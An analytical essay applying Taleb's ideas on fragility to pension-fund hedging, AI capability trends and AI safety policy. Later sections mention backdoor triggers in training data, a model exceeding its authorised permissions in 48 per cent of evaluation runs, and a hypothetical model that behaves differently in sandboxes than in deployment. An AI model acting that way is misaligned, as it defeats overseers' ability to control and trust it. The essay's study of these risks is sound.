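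Some of Meng's other arguments were weaker. He said that CalPERS's alternatives, long-term government bonds and a selection of less volatile shares, had saved more than $11 billion in the crash. But the fund had allocated a quarter of its money to those alternatives and only about $200 million to the hedges, so it could have kept both. The bonds helped because interest rates fell in 2020, but when rates rose in 2022, long-term bonds lost money along with shares. Meng also said that even if he had known the crisis was coming, he would have dropped the hedges and bet against shares directly, because that would have been cheaper. This may be true, but investors buy hedges to protect against crises they don't know are coming.

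Meng's best argument was that the hedge covered only $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in publicly traded shares, and that the options market was too small to protect much more. Even if Universa's method works well for its clients, it cannot protect everyone who owns shares, because somebody has to sell the puts and bear the losses in a crash.

### Choosing which shocks to withstand

CalPERS had to decide how much to spend, on which kind of hedge, and against what size of fall. Taleb's advice to change the exposure does not settle any of this. If protection costs c a year and would prevent a loss of D, it pays for itself when the yearly probability p of that loss satisfies

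p > c/D

Suppose a hospital can protect its generators from floods for $100,000 a year, and losing them would cost $50 million. The protection is worth buying if the chance of such a flood is above 1 in 500 a year. Keeping a second building empty for $20 million a year to avoid the same loss would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40 per cent. The managers can probably make both decisions without a good forecast, because one threshold is so low and the other so high. They need better probabilities for choices in between, or when the same money could pay for protection against either floods or cyberattacks.

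Robustness therefore requires less forecasting than predicting the shocks themselves, but it still requires some. Taleb replies that fragility is easier to see than probability. This is often true when people compare how different things respond to the same shock. An engineer can tell which of two hospitals on a river will flood first without knowing when the river will rise. Investors can often tell whether a surprise is likely to be good or bad. Taleb notes that surprises are usually good for a biotechnology company and almost always bad for a bank, because a loan never pays more than the agreed interest but may not be repaid at all.

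The reply does not cover buying options for profit. Taleb and colleagues describe Universa's strategy as profiting from the difference between the prices of selected options and the market jumps that follow. That works only if the options are underpriced, and deciding that they are requires a judgment about how often large jumps happen and how large they are, even without forecasting their dates.

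Fragility can also be hard to see. Fannie Mae's accounts showed it plainly, but those of UBS did not, and the bank's own analysts had missed it. Taleb's sixth principle for a robust economy is a ban on complex derivatives, on the grounds that nobody understands them.

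## What the argument implies for AI forecasts and AI risk

Anyone who buys AI shares, regulates AI companies or fears the technology relies on a forecast of how fast it will improve. One widely used measure of progress has followed a fairly smooth curve for years, which suggests people can extrapolate it. But particular achievements, such as the Olympiad gold medal of 2025, came much sooner than most forecasters expected.

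### A trend that has roughly held

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes, mostly on software tasks, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

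So the growth has stayed exponential but sped up. Extrapolating the 2025 trend would have given a horizon of only about six hours by November 2026, too low by a factor of about 4.5, though the change of tasks makes this comparison rough. As with an epidemic, a modest difference in the growth rate makes a large difference to the forecast. In another year, the 27-hour horizon would grow to about 90 hours at the old rate and 270 at the new one.

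In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. A new model reached about 12 hours in February, and within two months of her forecast Cotra had raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure is much closer to her first guess than to her second. But she had also warned that METR might struggle to write tasks long enough to measure the true horizon, so we can't tell from the November figure which guess was better.

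The measurements are rough as well. The 95 per cent confidence interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The curve is so steep that an error of 2.3 times shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months.

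A more awkward problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows yet how much difficulty rises between 27 hours and 270.

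The trend also comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, another research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at an 80 per cent success rate. Workplace horizons would be about a year and a half behind METR's if they were growing as fast, but Naam finds that OpenAI's is growing more slowly, so its lag is increasing.

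To predict when the trend will end, a forecaster needs a reason from outside the data, which Taleb's turkey lacked when it counted its meals. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, attributes the fast growth to rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of all computing costs. The post put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November figure shows no slowdown from that rate so far, but the prediction could still prove right in 2027.

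### From 6 per cent to 98 in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. The hardest, Tier 4, are research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3 per cent of them and most leading models solved none (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised Tier 4 (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised set has 43 problems, two of them public. The model therefore apparently missed one of the other 41.

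OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen some of the problems, which might explain a high score. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of the others, a difference that could be chance. On one problem, the model seems to have found a shortcut in a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about.

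People who followed the scores had some warning, since GPT-5 Pro had reached 13 per cent in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. But a test score is a poor guide to how fast the underlying ability is growing. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the model's skill minus the problem's difficulty, and that all the problems are about equally hard:

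| Skill minus difficulty (s) | Share of problems solved | Expected number out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| −9.2 | 0.01% | 0 |
| −2.7 | 6.3% | 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 24 |
| 3.7 | 97.6% | 47 |

Moving from −9.2 to −2.7 takes about as much improvement as moving from −2.7 to 3.7, but the first raises the score by three problems and the second by 44. Steady progress can therefore look like years of failure followed by a sudden breakthrough. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the rise more gradual, but anyone who inferred from the low scores of 2025 that research mathematics was decades away was extrapolating from the flat part of the curve.

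Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics helped to change his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027. He argues that models are already very good at well-defined problems, and that these matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new theories, he says, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know which training change will improve its next model. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields, and replies that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems without that ability.

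The reply works for mathematics. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether AI research resembles mathematics in the relevant way, because the best evidence is inside the companies. Patel relies partly on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The company's staff therefore know more than the public about what is coming, as the butcher knew more than the turkey, but they have not decided when it will happen.

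### Hattiangadi and Häggström on the wheel

In a video clip from a research institute in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi rejects the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. Häggström (2026) transcribes and replies to this argument in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Hattiangadi says the claim depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build smarter AI systems. Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do this, because people don't know how to build a machine smarter than themselves, or they would have done it already. Hattiangadi therefore calls the prospect "purely speculative" and concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

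Olle Häggström, who works at the same institute, compares Hattiangadi's argument with Taleb's passage about the wheel. Both rest on the observation that anyone who could fully describe a future invention could already build it. Taleb uses it to urge humility about forecasts, while Hattiangadi uses it to dismiss a danger. Häggström objects that Hattiangadi's argument relies on no fact about AI except that the machine doesn't exist yet, so it would rule out concern about any future technology. It would also rule out economists' growth forecasts, which assume inventions that nobody has made.

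Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, when nobody could yet build an atomic bomb, Einstein and Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility. Häggström says that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified and the letter had no rational basis.

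Häggström is right that not knowing how to build something is no reason to ignore it. His example is less useful for judging how likely superhuman AI is, because he chose it knowing the outcome. People also expected nuclear-powered cars and aeroplanes, along with many other technologies that never arrived. Hattiangadi could fairly say that "likely by 2030" is a strong claim that needs its own evidence. That evidence would have to come from trends like METR's and arguments like Patel's, both of which are open to dispute.

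The premise that building a mind requires knowing how it works is also weaker than it looks. Nobody at OpenAI could have written down the operations that solve a Tier 4 problem. Engineers set up a training process, and training produced those operations. Evolution likewise produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport makes a similar mistake to Hattiangadi's in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines, and also that we are many key innovations away from them. If we have no idea how to create them, we can't know how many innovations remain.

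### Why ignorance does not supply a probability

Not knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century does not justify putting the probability at 50 per cent. Some people arrive at that figure by treating catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely. The same reasoning gives 33 per cent if the possibilities are divided into three: AI never becomes powerful enough, it becomes powerful and stays under control, or it becomes powerful and causes a catastrophe. Both figures depend only on how the possibilities are listed and contain no information about AI.

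Even informed forecasters disagree widely about AI. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50 per cent chance of ending disastrously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. The questions and dates differ, but such a wide range gives no reason to treat any one figure as a measurement.

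Some decisions can be made even when probability estimates range widely. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that a safeguard would reduce its probability by a tenth, whatever that probability is. If the safeguard costs $10 billion, it pays for itself when the probability is above 0.1 per cent, and even the tournament's superforecasters would accept that it is. If it costs $5 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the disagreement between forecasters matters a great deal. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was small for practical purposes, since either figure is high enough to justify a serious plan.

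People who accept Taleb's scepticism still have to judge probabilities. His scepticism supports precautions with small downsides more firmly than those with large ones, unless one accepts the argument that ruin outweighs any finite loss, which would justify halting AI development at any probability of ruin above zero.

### Whether an AI catastrophe would be a black swan

By September 2026 newspapers were explaining the danger to general readers, and the headline of the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026) presupposes that they had heard of it. An AI catastrophe would therefore be a grey swan for most people who follow the subject, since none has happened but anyone can imagine one. It would be close to a white swan for Christiano, and a black swan for Newport and anyone else who had ruled it out. But "AI catastrophe" is a very broad category, so even a correct prediction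 of one could leave people unprepared for the particular event, just as a casino that listed "injury to a key performer" among its risks could still be unprepared for a tiger attack.

The term "black swan" fits better when it refers to a particular mechanism that nobody had listed. Attacks on AI systems provide some modest examples. Researchers discovered that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a model misclassify it. Later they found attacks that worked with physical objects, and others that hid a trigger in the training data. In *Position*, a paper that argues for an antifragile approach to AI safety, Jin and Lee (2025) say that the field considered each of these attacks unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it.

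Harms from many systems failing together are another candidate. If thousands of companies used the same model to approve payments, one odd input could stop them all on the same afternoon, even though each company had tested the model and found it reliable. Each failure would be small and familiar, but the scale would be a surprise, and no company's own records would contain any sign of it. Companies can reduce this exposure without foreseeing the input, for example by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure.

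### Rare inputs and static tests

AI safety researchers treated black swans as a technical problem before the public worried about them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, included black swans and other rare, extreme events under robustness, one of four areas where they thought the field needed research. They were concerned that models learn from common cases but must also act in uncommon ones. A self-driving car that has learned to stop at red lights may one day follow a lorry carrying traffic lights. For the same reason, AI weather models trained without examples of strong cyclones fail to forecast them.

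A fixed test is a weak defence against such inputs. Suppose a model causes a serious failure once in 100,000 uses. A test of 1,000 cases has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it will cause about 100 serious failures a day. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, passing all 1,000 cases rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, and only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

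Jin and Lee formalise the problem by comparing the real world with the developers' picture of it. Let π* be the policy that would work best in reality and π† the one that looks best in the developers' picture. If V is the real value of a policy, then the robustness gap is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

They call a large gap a black swan event. For example, an AI system might schedule maintenance on a power grid. A cautious schedule is worth 90, and the developers value it correctly. They value a cheaper schedule at 95, but their estimate leaves out a 1 per cent chance of a blackout, which would mean a loss of 5,000. The cheaper schedule's real value is therefore 95 − 50 = 45. The developers choose it, so the gap between the real values of the best schedule and the chosen one is 90 − 45 = 45.

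In general, the gap is at least

c − (δ + ε)

where c is the error in the developers' valuation of the policy they choose, δ is how much better that policy looks to them than the best one, and ε is their error in valuing the best one. In the example, these are 50, 5 and 0. The formula shows why more optimisation doesn't help. A better search among schedules will find the flawed one more reliably, as long as the blackout is missing from the picture.

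Jin and Lee go further and say that such failures are inevitable in complex systems, but their theorem supports a weaker claim. They prove that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture that leads to disaster. Disaster is therefore possible in almost any realistic setting, but the theorem doesn't show how often real developers hold such a picture. The record of attacks that surprised the field is better support for their pessimism.

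### Learning from failure

Their remedy is to keep testing after release. They want developers to expose systems to rare events in controlled conditions, invite outsiders to attack them, and add each new failure to a shared record, modelled on the public lists of software vulnerabilities. A system counts as antifragile in their sense if the average gap shrinks over time:

R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)]/T

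A system counts as fragile if R rises as T grows. Unlike Taleb and Douady's definition, this one depends on whether developers learn. By that test, ordinary debugging would count as antifragile if it worked well enough.

The measure is also partly circular. Calculating the gap requires knowing the real value of each policy, and therefore knowing about failures that nobody has thought of. Jin and Lee allow developers to use the best model they can build in place of reality. The gap will then omit any danger missing from that model, so R can fall year after year while the danger remains.

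OpenAI has tried something like the remedy. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it built an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but how much the zero result shows depends on the number of trials. A test built around the last incident may also tell developers little about the next one. Traders had the same problem after the 1987 crash, when they prepared for another one every October.

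The more serious objection is that some failures leave nobody able to learn from them. Häggström points out that trial and error has worked well because when an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the design. With a superintelligent AI that does not share human values, there might be no second attempt. Small risks of ruin add up here too. If a developer learns by trial and error and each failure has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of getting through 20 failures without an irreversible one is 82 per cent.

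Jin and Lee anticipate this. They want the failures to be recoverable and to happen in simulations or small trials, with conventional safeguards still in place. They present antifragility as a supplement to robustness. They concede that nobody can expect to eliminate rare failures, that publishing new attacks can help criminals, and that how to design systems that shrink the gap when feedback is scarce is still an open problem.

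Developers can learn how to prevent large failures from small ones if both have the same causes. If a model deletes the wrong file in a sandbox, developers may learn how it misreads instructions, and that lesson should carry over to more valuable files. But they may learn nothing from such mistakes about a model that can distinguish a sandbox from the real world and behaves differently in each. More sandbox experience could then increase developers' confidence without making anyone safer.

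### Planning, containment and robustness

Current proposals for AI rely on the same three kinds of protection that people use against floods and bank failures. One of these is planning, which for AI consists of risk assessments and safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is more useful than a general assurance because the company has to state its assumptions, which reviewers can then challenge. But it covers only the types of failure that someone has listed, and reviewers can check it only as far as the company allows. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of outside access.

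Containment requires predicting fewer kinds of failure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whatever caused the model to misbehave. But someone has to notice the problem and give the order, so the system is much better suited to visible failures than concealed ones. It also cannot recall anything that has already left the company's computers.

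In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a longer kind of halt. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so the delay is shorter than one doubling. The delay would be useful if evaluators could find the worst problems in that time, just as a trading halt is useful if traders can find out what happened in 15 minutes. If the problems take a year to appear, the wait will end too soon to catch them. Christiano would instead pause progress on the algorithms behind frontier models until security and alignment are ready, with no fixed date. That avoids restarting on schedule with the problem unsolved, but it leaves open who decides what counts as ready, and a mistaken pause would do more harm if it had no end date.

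The third kind of protection is to make everything else harder to damage. Hospitals can keep procedures that work without a network, software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them, and governments can stockpile protective equipment against an engineered disease. These measures are also worthwhile against human criminals and ordinary accidents, so a government can justify them without settling any argument about superintelligence. They are weakest in the case that worries Christiano most, because a capable AI system with harmful aims, unlike a flood, could search for whatever the defenders had left out.

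### Taleb on AI

Taleb's remarks about AI in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been about investing. On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell 17 per cent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Taleb told Bloomberg that day that a later fall could be two or three times as large. He has also warned that a market so dependent on a few AI companies is fragile, and that other companies may replace the early leaders.

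The second warning is that investors can be right that a technology will change the world and still lose money on the company that leads it. AltaVista was among the leading search engines of the late 1990s. People who expected internet search to become very valuable were correct, but most of the value went to Google. A binary forecast that AI will succeed is therefore of little help in predicting the payoff from any particular share.

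These remarks are as imprecise as Taleb's warning about Fannie Mae if read as predictions, but they are more useful as advice about exposure. When a company borrows to build data centres, investors can use its accounts to estimate how large a loss it could survive.
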